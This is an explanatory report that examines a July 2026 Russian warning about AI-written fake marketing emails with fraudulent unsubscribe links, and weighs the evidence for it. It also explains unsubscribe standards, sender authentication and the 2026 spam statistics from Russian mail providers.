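# AI-written fake marketing emails in Russia: the July 2026 warning and the evidence behind it

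## What Russians were warned about in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Pyotr Shcherbachenko, an associate professor at the Financial University under the Russian government, warned that fraudsters were sending Russians advertising emails written by artificial intelligence (AI). RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reported his warning in a short item, *Мошенники с помощью ИИ имитируют рекламные рассылки крупных компаний* ("Fraudsters use AI to imitate large companies' advertising mailings", 2026). Shcherbachenko said the emails include a link to unsubscribe or report spam, which leads to a form that collects personal data.

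The fraud is a kind of phishing, which means tricking people into handing over data or money by posing as someone they trust. Many phishing emails imitate a bank or a government office, but the ones Shcherbachenko described imitate marketing emails, the bulk advertisements a company sends to its mailing list. Marketing emails commonly end with an unsubscribe link, which the fraudsters replace with their own link. The AI is a language model, a system that writes text on request, such as ChatGPT. An email counts as AI-written here if a language model wrote most of it.

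### The interview of 30 July

Shcherbachenko told RIA Novosti that the attackers generate the emails with AI, which makes them look very natural. He said they imitate the style of real companies or even adapt the message to a particular person.

That last remark could describe an email that greets the recipient by first name, as ordinary newsletters do. It could also describe one that mentions last week's order from a particular shop, which is far more worrying because the sender must already hold data about the recipient. Phishing of the second kind, written for one person or a small group using facts about them, is called targeted phishing or spear phishing. Shcherbachenko gave no example, so it is unclear which kind he meant.

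Recipients who click the link to stop the advertising or report it as spam land on a form. It asks for their full name, phone number and email address, and sometimes their passport and bank card details, supposedly to identify them. These details differ in how useful they are to a thief. The sender already has the email address, but the internal passport is the main identity document within Russia, and card details can give a thief access to the person's money.

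He did not say what the fraudsters do with the data once the victim has completed the form. He advised people never to follow links in suspicious emails, not to fill in personal data, and always to check the sender's address carefully. The rule about links only helps if the reader already finds an email suspicious, and the emails he warned about are dangerous because they look natural. Researchers have tested this type of advice on real employees and volunteers.

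The item is a few paragraphs long. Its main picture is an archive photograph of a mobile phone receiving a call from an unknown number, not of an email.

### The warnings of 5 and 9 July

Most of this was already in the Russian press. On 5 July Senator Artem Sheikin, deputy chair of the digital economy council attached to the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament), had described the false unsubscribe button to TASS, another state news agency. Vesti.ru's *Мошенники маскируют свои ссылки под кнопку "отписаться от рассылки"* has the longest quotation from him. The email looks like an ordinary advertisement, with a standard unsubscribe notice at the bottom. The link opens a form, which may be titled "refusal of mailings", "complaint about spam", "confirmation of unsubscription" or "form for deleting an address from the database". The form asks for a surname, first name, phone number,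 email address and other information, instead of a simple confirmation.

Sheikin went further than Shcherbachenko. He said the fraudsters can use the stolen data for new phishing emails, phone calls, or attacks aimed at the particular person. That would make the form the first stage of a longer fraud, and a victim who loses only a name and a phone number may notice nothing until a convincing call comes weeks later. He also said, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Мошенники придумали новую схему с кнопкой "отписаться от рассылки"* (2026), that the victim acts out of irritation rather than fear. Much of the usual advice about fraud is to beware of threats and urgency, which an unwanted advertisement doesn't contain.

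He also gave slightly different advice, telling recipients to delete a doubtful message, mark it as spam, or check the sender through the official website of the company that supposedly sent it. Checking the company's website is a stronger test than looking at the sender's address because it takes the reader outside the email. According to Channel One's *«Жалоба на спам» от аферистов* (2026), Sheikin added that a genuine unsubscribe process requires no passport data, phone number or other personal information.

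Neither Vesti.ru's long quotation nor Lenta.ru's *Россиянам рассказали о новой мошеннической схеме* (2026) mentions AI. The scheme Sheikin described works with text from any source, including a genuine company newsletter with one link changed.

Denis Nazarenko brought AI into the warnings four days later, when he spoke to the news site Gazeta.ru on 9 July. He heads technical sales support at UDV Group, a Russian developer of cybersecurity products. *Эксперт рассказал, как мошенники маскируют фишинговые ссылки в рассылке* (2026) is the fullest retelling of his comments, published by Prime, a business news agency in the same state media group as RIA Novosti. Nazarenko said people are tired of spam and press "unsubscribe" almost automatically. The link behind the button, he said, may lead to a form for personal data, spread malicious software, or ask for the login and password of a work account.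 Sometimes the fraudsters only want the click, which confirms that somebody reads mail at that address. In that case, following the link does no immediate harm, but the risk rises if the visitor enters a password or downloads a file.

He spoke only briefly about AI, saying that the emails looked better than before and that, since AI came into wide use, phishing messages less often looked like crude forgeries with obvious mistakes, odd layout and unnatural language. A plausible fake may still get details wrong, such as the recipient's city or company or the topic of the subscription, or mention a service the person never used.

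This is slightly at odds with Shcherbachenko's claim about personalised messages, because a sender who names the wrong city is guessing or has old or muddled data. Both accounts can be true if they describe different emails, or if personalisation often fails. Under Nazarenko's description, readers can look for errors in the text, while under Shcherbachenko's they can mainly check the sender's address.

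Other outlets carried similar material around the same time. On 8 July Argumenty i Fakty's *Специалисты рассказали, как мошенники маскируют фишинг под отписку* (2026) reported a warning from specialists that fake unsubscribe buttons might be used to draw recipients into a dialogue. On 13 July the Russian technology news site CNews published *UDV Group* (2026), in which UDV Group representatives said that the scheme was not yet a mass trend but already looked like a new wave of phishing. This is the only July statement about how common the trick was, and it includes no figure. UDV Group sells protection against such attacks, so it had no obvious reason to play down the threat.

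### How the wording changed

The headlines differed slightly from what these people said, but the differences all affect how large and new the fraud appears.

Shcherbachenko refers to "real" companies in his quotation, and the word "large" appears only in RIA Novosti's headline. The difference affects how many people might receive a convincing fake, because a real company may be a supermarket chain with millions of subscribers or a dental clinic with three hundred. RIA Novosti also does not call the scheme new in its text.

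Just over two hours later, at 9:30, the advertising trade site Sostav.ru retold the story in *Мошенники с помощью ИИ подделывают рекламные рассылки крупных компаний* (2026). Its subheading said that Russians had been warned about a new scheme for stealing personal data. The first sentence said that fraudsters had "begun" to use AI to imitate the emails of large companies, and the next paragraph instead called the imitated companies "well-known". Sostav.ru gave the RIA item as its source for all of this. One claim is weaker than in the original. Shcherbachenko said that attackers generate such emails, whereas Sostav.ru said only that neural networks make it possible for attackers to imitate a company's style.

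Nazarenko's claim changed in a similar way. He said that phishing messages less often looked crude after AI came into wide use, which suggests a link but does not state one. The headline of state broadcaster RT's *Россиян предупредили, что фишинговые письма стали правдоподобнее из-за ИИ* (2026) says that phishing emails became more plausible because of AI. RT also ended his quotation after the words about crude forgeries, leaving out the point most useful to readers, that details still give the fakes away.

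Some outlets made the scheme Sheikin described sound newer than his quoted words did. The quotation in Vesti.ru does not contain the word "new", but Lenta.ru reported him as saying that fraudsters had lately begun actively using a new scheme, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote that they had invented one. He may well have used the word elsewhere in his remarks to TASS. *Казанцев предупредили о краже персональных данных через фальшивый отказ от спама* (2026), in the local paper Vechernyaya Kazan, presented the same remarks as a warning to the people of Kazan, although it credited them to the senator and TASS and reported no case there.

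The false unsubscribe link was already in use, at least in the United States, more than a year before the Russian warnings. In May 2025 the University of California, San Francisco warned in *Click Here to Unsubscribe* (2025) about emails that offered financial services, gave a WhatsApp number for replies, and hid a malicious address in the "unsubscribe" button. The trick may have reached Russian mailboxes in large numbers only in the summer of 2026, which would justify the phrase "new wave", but nobody quoted in July gave figures to show this.

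By 30 July, Russian readers had heard about the button, the spam complaint form and the improved look of the emails. Shcherbachenko added the passport and card details. He also said that AI writes these particular emails, a much more direct claim than Nazarenko's that phishing had generally improved since AI spread.

### What the interview does not establish

A statement like Shcherbachenko's can describe the steps of a fraud clearly enough for someone to recognise it, and it shows that a person who follows the subject thinks the fraud deserves attention. It would also be a kind of testimony if he had handled such emails. But he did not say in the interview whether he had examined any himself, heard about them from colleagues or victims, or was repeating what the press had reported since 5 July.

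Three people described much the same trick in July, but the published texts do not show whether each had come across the emails separately. Their statements confirm one another only if they had. The three statements should count as one if the later speakers had read the earlier reports, or if all three relied on one security firm's observations.

Shcherbachenko regularly comments on many kinds of fraud. On 12 June, Anastasia Belousova (2026), in *IT-эксперт Щербаченко*, reported his views on cloned voices, deepfake video, forged documents and invented goods on online marketplaces. He told her that fraudsters now use neural networks to study a person in minutes, which used to take them hours. His July remark about personalised emails seems to apply that general view. He may be right, but the July interview could be based on what language models are known to be able to do rather than on any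 particular batch of emails.

The most serious gap is in the evidence that AI wrote the emails. Shcherbachenko says the attackers use AI, which makes the emails look natural. But a fluent email in a company's style is only weak evidence of AI, because a fraudster who writes good Russian or copies a genuine newsletter and replaces the link could also have produced it. The interview mentions none of the stronger evidence an investigator would need to show that AI was used, such as traces left in the message, the fraudsters' own tools or accounts, or a statistical test run over many messages.

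The warning also contains no sample email. A sample would let other specialists check the sending address and follow the link to see who registered the site, and would let ordinary readers compare the fake with their own mail. The warning doesn't name any imitated company, so no company had reason to confirm or deny the story or alert its customers. It omits the number of emails, the number of people who filled in the form, and the period over which the emails arrived, so the statement that "fraudsters send Russians AI-generated advertising emails" could describe a few dozen recipients or ten million.

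Russian news sites regularly publish fraud warnings like these, and most quote one speaker, describe one scheme and give some advice. Beneath its article on Sheikin, Vesti.ru listed eight earlier items on fraud from roughly the previous three months, including ones about fake group chats, a fake mailing in the digital ministry's name and a fake petition. Six hours before the Shcherbachenko interview, RIA Novosti had posted a warning about a different "new scheme", aimed at Russians returning from abroad. When warnings are this frequent, another one takes little effort to issue, and an editor has little reason to wait for evidence before publishing it.

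### Coverage after July

In news coverage up to early December 2026, neither the police nor any mail service appears to have confirmed the 30 July claim, and no company appears to have said that fraudsters copied its mailings in the way Shcherbachenko described. This is only weak evidence that the emails were rare, because companies do not always publicise such fraud and the press could easily miss a small case.

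Shcherbachenko later spoke about other frauds. On 7 September, in RT's *Доцент Щербаченко* (2026), he described fake messages sent to schoolchildren in their class teachers' names. On 29 October, Dmitry Runkevich's *Доцент Щербаченко* (2026) reported Shcherbachenko's warning about malicious links disguised as documents in messaging apps.

On 2 October, Prime's *Россиянам напомнили о главных правилах защиты от мошенников с ИИ* (2026) claimed that AI had radically changed the scale and persuasiveness of existing schemes but had not created fundamentally new ones. That describes the unsubscribe trick better than the phrase "new scheme" does, because the trick is older than the July warnings and does not depend on AI. The claim is still an assertion, though scale and persuasiveness can both be measured.

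On 12 November, Sheikin described a related fraud in *Сенатор Шейкин рассказал о схеме мошенников с «отключением платной подписки»* (2026), published in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. The message tells people that they have a paid subscription to some service and must follow a link to cancel it or risk losing money. As with the July emails, the recipient clicks to get rid of something unwanted, but this message relies on worry about an invented charge, while the July emails needed only annoyance. The senator's warning does not confirm that anyone was sending AI-written marketing emails in July.

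## How a real unsubscribe link works and what the fake one asks for

To take a customer off its mailing list, a company only needs to know which email address to remove, and a genuine unsubscribe link normally contains that information already. The company doesn't need the customer's full name, phone number or passport details.

### From the shop to the inbox

Lampa, a fictional lighting shop, owns the domain lampa.example. A customer, Olga, agreed to receive its offers when she bought a desk lamp. Lampa keeps its subscriber list with a mailing service, a firm that sends bulk email for other companies. When the shop has a sale, an employee writes one advertisement, and the mailing service makes a separate copy for each subscriber. Olga's copy goes to her mail provider, such as Yandex Mail or Gmail. The provider checks where the email came from, then puts it in her inbox or spam folder, or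 refuses it.

The unsubscribe link in Olga's email contains a long code unique to her copy. When she clicks, the mailing service looks up the code in its database, finds her address and Lampa's list, and removes her. This only works if each person gets their own copy, so Yandex Cloud's documentation warns customers that they can add its unsubscribe mechanism only to an email with one recipient.

Many marketing emails contain a second unsubscribe link in the header, a block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Palisade's *One-click unsubscribe and the RFC 8058 header pair* explains that a 1998 internet standard, RFC 2369, defined a header field named List-Unsubscribe so that mail programs could offer their own unsubscribe command. If Olga sees an "Unsubscribe" button beside the sender's name, outside the advertisement, her mail provider has put it there using the link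 in that field.

Anti-spam software often opens every link in an email to look for malicious content. When it opened the hidden link, it could unsubscribe people who hadn't clicked anything, according to *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017), a note from CSA, a certification scheme for bulk senders. Senders could prevent this by adding a web page that asks the visitor to confirm, which is why some genuine links lead to a page with one more button. But a mail provider's software can't reliably press that button for Olga, so the confirmation page broke the built-in command.

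*Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) sets out the solution, a standard called RFC 8058. The sender adds another header field to show the mail provider that the link works with one click. When Olga presses the built-in button, her provider sends the mailing service a short automatic request that always contains the same fixed phrase. The service can distinguish this request from an ordinary visit, so it removes her at once but removes nobody when software merely opens the link. Documentation from Twilio, a company whose customers send bulk email, likewise says that a visitor to the link can see a confirmation page, while the automatic request should take effect immediately.

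One-click unsubscribing gives the sender no chance to ask Olga for anything. The link itself must identify both the recipient and the list, and the request can't include cookies or a login. Each subscriber therefore needs a separate copy of the email, which Levine (2017) called the disadvantage of the design in a message to the developers of the mailing-list program Mailman. The standard also recommends that the link include a code outsiders can't guess. Without one, a spammer could put Lampa's unsubscribe links into unrelated junk mail, and people who reported the junk might be unsubscribed from Lampa's list without knowing it.

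### What a genuine sender may ask for

Some honest companies do ask for an email address, because their systems send every recipient the same link and can't tell who clicked it. According to Popular Science's *That ‘unsubscribe’ button may be a scam*, this is generally safe, but no legitimate business will ask for a username and password after someone clicks unsubscribe.

A box for an email address is therefore only weak evidence of fraud. The sender already has the address, but a legitimate sender may be using an old system that requires it again. A request for a phone number is much stronger evidence. According to Prime, Nazarenko, the UDV Group manager who gave one of the July warnings, said that real unsubscribing doesn't require one. Passport and card details are not needed to remove an address from a list. Scammers request them on the fake forms, supposedly to identify the person, but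 Olga is listed by her email address, and the mailing list has no passport number to compare with the one she enters.

Olga ordinarily complains about spam by pressing a button in her mailbox, which sends the complaint to her mail provider, not by filling in a form like the fake "complaint about spam" one. Spam Resource (2025), a blog by an email specialist, says that Yahoo and Microsoft pass individual complaints back to registered senders, who often unsubscribe the person straight away, but that Gmail doesn't pass them back. A formal complaint to Russia's Federal Antimonopoly Service, which enforces the advertising law, does require the complainant's name, but people file it through the agency, not through a link in the advertisement.

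The built-in button would protect Olga from the form even in a fake email. A fraudster can copy the one-click header fields, but pressing the button would only send the fixed phrase in the background, without opening a page that asks for her passport. The fraudster would learn that somebody reads mail at her address. Levine and Herkula acknowledge this risk but point out that a sender can test an address more simply by embedding an image and seeing whether the recipient's mail program loads it.

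*Fighting spam*, a help page for Yandex's mailbox, says that pressing "Unsubscribe" moves the email to Trash and stops further messages from the sender. If the request fails, later messages go to the spam folder. Not every email has the button. Twilio notes that mail providers decide when to display it and may leave it out if the sender has a poor reputation. Some older unsubscribe links in email headers lack the one-click feature, so a mail program may open a web page instead, which calls for the usual caution.

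### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

Email originally had no check on the sender, so anyone could write any address in the "From" line. Yandex warns its users that spammers still put other people's addresses there. Sender authentication is a set of three technical checks of whether the domain a message appears to come from authorised it. Olga's mail provider runs these checks before she sees the email.

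The provider first checks the server that delivered the message. Lampa lists the servers allowed to send its mail in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that computers use to find websites and mail servers. Sender Policy Framework (SPF) compares the delivering server with that list. However, SPF checks the return address, which is used for undeliverable mail and which Olga doesn't normally see. A fraudster could put Lampa in the visible "From" line, use another domain in the return address, and pass SPF for that other domain.

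With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the message and some of its header fields. The receiving mail provider then fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's DNS record and uses it to check the signature. If a fraudster changes the unsubscribe link in a genuine Lampa newsletter, the signature no longer matches the message. The fraudster can add a new signature from another domain, but can't produce Lampa's without its key. Under RFC 8058, which relies on this protection, a DKIM signature must cover the unsubscribe fields, and mail providers should not offer one-click unsubscribing without it.

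Neither check is tied to the sender address Olga sees. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) adds that link by requiring the domain in the visible "From" line to match the domain used in DKIM or SPF, according to the documentation of OneSignal, another company that sends messages for businesses. One matching pass is enough. If both fail, the provider looks up Lampa's instruction for such emails. *DMARC in 2026* lists three possible instructions: "none", which only monitors the problem, "quarantine", which sends the message to spam, and "reject". *DKIM, DMARC и SPF*, a help page from the Russian domain registrar Rucenter, also describes using DMARC to decide what happens to an email that fails.

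A fraudster could register lampa-sale.example, a lookalike domain chosen to resemble a real company's. Because the fraudster owns the domain and can publish the necessary records for it, an email from offers@lampa-sale.example can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The email does come from the domain in its "From" line, and none of the three checks compares that domain with the one used by the shop Olga has in mind. In November, RT reported Shcherbachenko, the academic behind the 30 July warning, as saying that fraudsters copy the domains of official sites as well as their design.

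Real domains can also be forged. OneSignal advises companies to start with a DMARC record set to "none", which satisfies the big mail providers' requirement, and to tighten it after reviewing a few weeks of reports. A company that never tightens it has not asked anyone to block forgeries, so its customers depend on their mail provider's other filters.

A break-in at a mailing service creates another danger. Arntz (2026) reported in *Crypto customers targeted by scammers after email marketing provider breach* that a breach at the email marketing company Brevo had exposed customers of the cryptocurrency businesses Trezor, CoinTracking and BitBox to phishing emails. Mailing lists show fraudsters who subscribes to which company, so they don't have to guess. If an intruder can also send email through a company's own account, the messages may pass all three checks for the company's real domain,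 and Olga might find nothing wrong with the sender's address even if she examined it carefully.

### The rules for bulk senders

Mail providers have turned many of these technical options into requirements. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required SPF, DKIM and DMARC from senders of more than 5,000 emails a day. According to the City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*, senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing, handle each request within two days, and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of emails.

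Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes gradual enforcement, with error codes that show senders what to fix. Google became stricter in November 2025. Letteros, which makes email marketing software, says Gmail and Yahoo have since blocked non-compliant bulk email instead of sending it to spam.

Microsoft introduced similar requirements in May 2025 and rejects non-compliant mail to Outlook, according to the *Bulk Sender Compliance Guide*, published by a vendor. EmailLabs, which sells email delivery services, says the requirements apply to anyone sending more than 5,000 emails a day to Microsoft's consumer addresses, including Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live.com. Google uses the same threshold.

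Yandex's rules matter more for Russian readers, and they cover the recipient's experience in more detail. Yandex's *Sending a large number of messages* allows a company to add people to a mailing list only with their explicit consent or at their request, and the recipient must confirm the address. Every email must explain how to unsubscribe, and doing so must take no more than ten minutes and not require logging in, registering or recovering a password. The link in the List-Unsubscribe header must remove the recipient immediately. Yandex requires SPF and DKIM and recommends DMARC. It may reject mailings that break its mandatory rules, or treat those mailings as spam.

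Marketers give less consistent accounts of the requirements at Mail.ru, the other large Russian provider. Suped's *What are Mail.ru's DMARC, SPF, and DKIM alignment requirements?* quotes a translated message from Mail.ru, relayed by a marketer, that required either SPF or DKIM and matching domains. Suped advises senders to match the "From" domain to the domains used for SPF and DKIM, and to set up DMARC even if its policy is only "none". Letteros' *Key requirements from Gmail and Yahoo* recommends that senders to Mail.ru set up all three checks and join its feedback loop, which tells them about complaints.

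These rules make it difficult to send bulk email that falsely carries lampa.example in the "From" line. They do less to stop the owner of a lookalike domain, who can meet the technical conditions and might stay below 5,000 emails a day. Providers then rely more on complaints from users, and the July trick may reduce those complaints, because someone who has just filled in a fake spam complaint probably thinks the matter is settled and may not press the real spam button.

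Russian law also gives Olga the right to stop the advertising. Article 18 of the 2006 Federal Law on Advertising permits advertising over telecommunications networks only with the recipient's prior consent. The sender must prove that it had consent and stop immediately when the recipient demands it. The rule does not require a particular link or button. According to Postmypost's *Unsubscribe from the mailing list*, a marketing glossary, the legislation requires an unsubscribe link in every email except transactional ones, such as receipts. Letteros advises senders to let people unsubscribe without registering, confirming or giving a reason.

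Fraudsters won't obey Article 18, but it is still useful for judging the pretext on their form. The law puts the burden of proof on the advertiser, but a page that makes Olga prove who she is before the advertising stops shifts it to her.

### A real and a fake email compared

Suppose Olga receives two emails about a lamp sale in the same week, one from Lampa and one from a fraudster. The table shows how they differ and whether a language model could remove each difference.

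| | Real email | Fake email | Can AI writing remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's domain | lampa.example | lampa-sale.example | No. Only Lampa controls its own domain |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Pass for lampa.example | May pass for lampa-sale.example | No, but Olga's mailbox may show no warning about either email |
| Link destination | Lampa's site or its mailing service | A site that the fraudster controls | No |
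| Data requested | Nothing, or only her email address | Name, phone number and email address, perhaps passport and card details | No, if the fraudster wants the data |
| Language and style | Fluent, in the shop's usual manner | Potentially the same | Yes |
| Details about Olga | Her actual order or subscription | Absent or wrong, unless the sender has data about her | Only if the fraudster supplies the facts |

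Language used to be the easiest of these differences to spot because it required no technical knowledge. A language model can correct the grammar and imitate the shop's tone. It can also write a more plausible explanation of why the form needs a passport number, which matters because the success of such a strange request depends heavily on its wording. It can suggest a convincing name for a lookalike domain, but it can't give the fraudster access to the shop's real domain.

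The sender's domain is informative but easy to misread. Companies often send newsletters from a subdomain. Lampa's could be sale.lampa.example, which only the owner of lampa.example can create. A hyphenated name like lampa-sale.example is a separate domain that anyone can register. An address that begins with "lampa" but ends in another domain belongs to that domain's owner. Yandex similarly teaches its users that in a genuine Yandex link, a slash must follow yandex.com, not a dot.

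Olga can see where a link leads by holding the mouse pointer over it, as Yandex recommends. This test can give false alarms with marketing emails, because many mailing services route links through their own domains to count clicks. So an unfamiliar domain might belong to Lampa's mailing service or to a fraudster. Olga can avoid the problem by opening Lampa's website herself and changing her subscription there.

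The data request is the clearest difference, although she sees it only after clicking. The fraudster can make the form look exactly like Lampa's website but still has to ask for the data. A link that spreads malicious software or only tests whether an address is active needs no form, so the absence of questions doesn't prove that a link is safe. Researchers have tested whether people notice any of these differences in practice.

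### How old the trick is

False promises to unsubscribe people are at least 24 years old. On 2 April 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, published the results of a test in *International Netforce Launches Law Enforcement Effort*. Together with American state agencies and Canadian partners, it had selected more than 200 emails that offered to remove recipients from a spam list. The emails came from a database of over ten million unwanted messages, mostly forwarded by the public. Investigators sent removal requests from dummy email accounts. The FTC said most of the requests didn't get through because the vast majority of the addresses they were sent to were invalid.

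The agency later put the figure at 63% but described it in two ways. At a public forum, an FTC speaker said 63% of the removal links and addresses in the sample didn't work. *False Claims in Spam*, an FTC staff report, said 63% of removal requests were not honoured. The two descriptions differ because a spammer can receive a request through a working link and ignore it. The 2002 announcement fits the first description better.

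Charles Harwood, an FTC regional director, said in ClickZ's *Netforce Takes a Bite Out of Spam* that the agencies' test had found no evidence of increased spam from the links that worked, contrary to the common belief that replying to spam brings more of it. That is reassuring but limited, because if 63% of about 200 links were dead, only around 75 worked.

The FTC tested whether removal requests worked, not whether the links led to data-stealing forms like those in the July fraud. According to the FTC's *Putting a Lid on Deceptive Spam* (2002), people had complained about links that led nowhere, and the agency warned 77 marketers to stop using them. By 2003 the agency was also arguing in two lawsuits that failing to honour a "remove me" offer was a deceptive practice (FTC, 2003).

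The other half of the trick, posing as a company to collect personal data, was also in use by then. Los Angeles Times' *FTC Suit Targets Six in Deceptive ‘Spamming’*, from 2002, describes a defendant who used the logos of Prudential and Fannie Mae, two well-known American financial institutions, to collect people's incomes and home values. The defendant also used false return addresses, so 30,000 error messages and removal requests went to an innocent party. It is unclear when someone first combined the two halves by putting a data form behind the unsubscribe link, but by May 2025 at least one American university was warning about malicious addresses behind unsubscribe buttons.

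The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 required commercial emails to include a working way to opt out. Techdirt's *Revisiting The Unsubscribe Link* later reported an anti-spam company's claim that only 10 to 15% of opt-out links in spam were invalid. The samples and methods differed from those behind the earlier 63% figure, so the law may not explain the fall.

Established online retailers were much better at honouring unsubscribe requests than the spammers of 2002. The FTC signed up for retailers' mailings from three new email accounts and asked to unsubscribe six weeks later. 89% of the retailers honoured all three requests. The other 11% failed to honour at least one, so a sender that ignores an unsubscribe request is not necessarily a phisher.

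### How often the links are dangerous

The best-known recent estimate of how many unsubscribe links are bad comes from DNSFilter, an American security company, which puts it at one in 644, or about 0.16%. Its chief technology officer, TK Keanini, spoke to the Wall Street Journal about unsubscribe links in June 2025, and other outlets repeated the company's figure. At that rate, someone who clicked one randomly chosen unsubscribe link every week would meet a bad one about once every twelve years.

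Retellings of the one-in-644 figure disagree about what was counted and how certain the danger is. Popular Science wrote that one in 644 links may send people to "possibly malicious sites". Entrepreneur referred to clicks and a "potentially malicious website". eSecurity Planet's *Think Before You Click* (2025) said that at least one link in 644 leads to a malicious website, which drops the doubt and turns the estimate into a minimum. Counting links and counting clicks can give very different results because, if people mostly avoid suspicious emails, dangerous links will make up a smaller share of clicks than of all the links in their mailboxes.

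DNSFilter seems to have counted something like clicks, since it blocks threats at the DNS level and so sees a request when a customer's device looks up a website's address. It says it handles more than 130 billion such requests a day. But a lookup doesn't by itself show that someone pressed "unsubscribe" in an email, and DNSFilter doesn't appear to have published how it identified those cases or what it counted as malicious. It also sells protection against dangerous links, so it benefits when people worry about them. The figure is a vendor's estimate of unknown accuracy, and it isn't specific to Russia.

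Spam Resource thought the resulting advice went too far. It argued that links from senders the reader recognises are almost always safe, and that a criminal would sooner put the malicious link in plain view, perhaps in a fake invoice, than wait for someone to unsubscribe. People who never unsubscribe also keep getting mail they don't want. The argument is convincing for ordinary newsletters, and an average of one in 644 is consistent with it. But it is less convincing for the emails in the July warnings, because Olga would recognise Lampa's name in the fake email as well as in the real one. Spam Resource also recommended using the mail program's built-in unsubscribe option where there is one, which doesn't require her to tell the two apart.

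## What Russian mail services and security firms counted in 2026

Nobody who warned about false unsubscribe links in July said how many people had received them. The closest thing to a measure is the spam and phishing figures that Russian mail services and security firms published in 2026. These are provider counts, meaning that each company counts what its own systems detect or block. None has a separate category for fake marketing emails, and even their general trends differ. Pochta Mail, the mailbox service of Mail.ru, reported less spam than in 2025, while Yandex reported much more phishing.

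### Opposite trends at the two big mail services

Pochta Mail blocked more than 12 billion malicious and spam emails in the first half of 2026, 14% fewer than in the first half of 2025, according to CNews' *Спама стало меньше, но новых угроз — больше* (2026). The service also reported blocking 66 million fraudulent emails a day, about the same as a year earlier.

Those two comparisons are hard to reconcile. Over 181 days, 66 million a day comes to almost 12 billion, so the daily figure seems to be the half-year total divided by 181. If the total fell by 14%, the daily average in 2025 must have been about 77 million. Pochta Mail may have worded the second comparison loosely. The arithmetic also suggests that it uses "fraudulent" for everything it blocks, including ordinary junk mail.

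Phishing fell overall, but one kind grew. *Смена тактики* (VerKo, 2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, described a second-quarter surge in emails that imitated business correspondence. They carried RAR archives, a type of compressed file, containing malicious programs disguised as spreadsheets, invoices and commercial offers. In May these attacks made up as much as 30% of all fraudulent emails at Pochta Mail.

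Yandex 360, the Yandex business that includes its mail service, released its first-half figures on 30 July. According to CNews' *«Яндекс 360»: почтовые спамеры перешли к точечным атакам вместо массовых рассылок* (2026), total mail traffic grew by 12% to 50 billion emails. Yandex's filter blocked 73% more malicious emails on arrival and sent another 5.7 billion emails to spam folders, 3% more than a year earlier. Nikita Statsenko (2026) reported in *В 2026 году случаи фишинга участились на 45%* that the number of phishing messages rose by 45%.

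The 73% increase is probably the least informative of these numbers about fraudsters. Yandex said that better early detection had made the increase possible. The mail server may now refuse, and count, emails that in 2025 would have reached the spam folder or the inbox. The spam folder figures fit this explanation. They grew more slowly than total traffic, so the folder's size relative to all mail fell from about 12.4% to 11.4%, as one would expect if the filter had started to stop some of these emails earlier.

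The 45% rise in phishing is better evidence of a real increase. Traffic grew by only 12%, so phishing per email rose by about 29%. But a filter that has become better at catching malicious mail has probably become better at recognising phishing too, and that improvement may also explain some of the 45%.

VerKo (2026) reported in *«Почта Mail» заблокировала 5 млрд спам-писем за три месяца* that Pochta Mail blocked 5 billion spam emails in the third quarter, or about 54 million a day, down from 66 million a day in the first half. Users received 38 billion emails in the quarter, 12% more than a year earlier, while spam and phishing fell by a third. According to CNews' *Аналитика «Почты Mail» за III квартал 2026 г* (2026), the company attributed the decline to five new spam filters, improved machine-learning models and a change in the attackers' tactics.

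Yandex and Pochta Mail both cited better filtering, Yandex to explain a rise in its count and Pochta Mail to explain a fall. Both could be right, because a better filter catches more of the spam that arrives, but spammers may then send less to a service where little gets through. Without knowing how each filter changed, nobody can tell from a rise or fall in the count whether fraudsters sent more or less.

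The counts also leave out fake emails that got past the filter, unless someone reported them later. If the July claim is right and language models make fake newsletters look natural to software as well as to people, more of them will reach the inbox uncounted, and the first visible effect could be a fall in blocked mail.

### From mass mailings to small batches

Both services said spammers had changed their methods. According to Yandex, attackers used to send hundreds of thousands of emails within minutes, but now split a mailing into small batches and spread them over the day, hoping more will get through. Statsenko said this makes a mailing look less suspicious to anti-spam systems. Yandex said its servers still block a large part of such mail on arrival.

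Splitting a mailing into small batches avoids a sudden burst of similar messages from an unfamiliar sender, which is an obvious warning sign. It may also keep a fraudster below the bulk-sender threshold of 5,000 emails a day.

Pochta Mail instead said that fraudsters had studied users' interests and digital habits more closely, and so could attack less often with more personalised messages. Personalising emails is different from sending them in small batches, because a fraudster can split 300,000 identical emails into 300 batches of a thousand without learning anything about the recipients. Yandex called the new campaigns targeted as well as small, so both changes may be happening together.

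Pochta Mail's account supports Shcherbachenko's remark about personalised messages in general terms, but its main example from the third quarter is much less personal. As the school year began, fraudulent emails disguised as offers of tutoring, courses and children's clubs made up 10% of all blocked emails, according to CNews. If that share applies to the 5 billion total, that is about 500 million emails. Sending that many emails on one seasonal theme looks more like an old-fashioned mass mailing than targeted phishing.

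Neither change proves that the senders used AI. Batching needs only a sending schedule, and personal details can come from a stolen customer list. A language model could reword each batch so that filters looking for repeated text find less of it. Several security specialists gave AI a larger role in Anna Shvetsova's *Фишинг занял самую большую долю среди угроз в интернете* (2026), an article on the telecoms news site ComNews. Dmitry Livshin, head of Cyber Business Consulting, called attackers' wide use of AI the main difference in phishing in 2026. He said that emails and fake sites had fewer errors and were well personalised. Mikhail Timaev of IT Task said that AI helps attackers adapt their scripts to a particular audience. Both men were giving professional opinions, without figures. Researchers have tried to estimate AI authorship more directly from the text of large collections of emails.

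### What the corporate mail filters caught

Firms that protect company mailboxes see a different mix of mail. F6, a Russian security company, published first-half results from its Business Email Protection system. CNews' *В списке входящих* (2026) reports that the system analysed about 1.5 billion corporate messages and found 24.8 million unwanted and 196,000 malicious ones. About one message in 60 was unwanted, and about one in 7,700 was malicious.

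At F6's clients, unwanted emails outnumbered malicious ones by more than 120 to one. The ratio in private mailboxes may be very different, but a total that combines malicious mail with spam, like Pochta Mail's 12 billion, could be overwhelmingly spam, so it could fall by 14% even while phishing rose.

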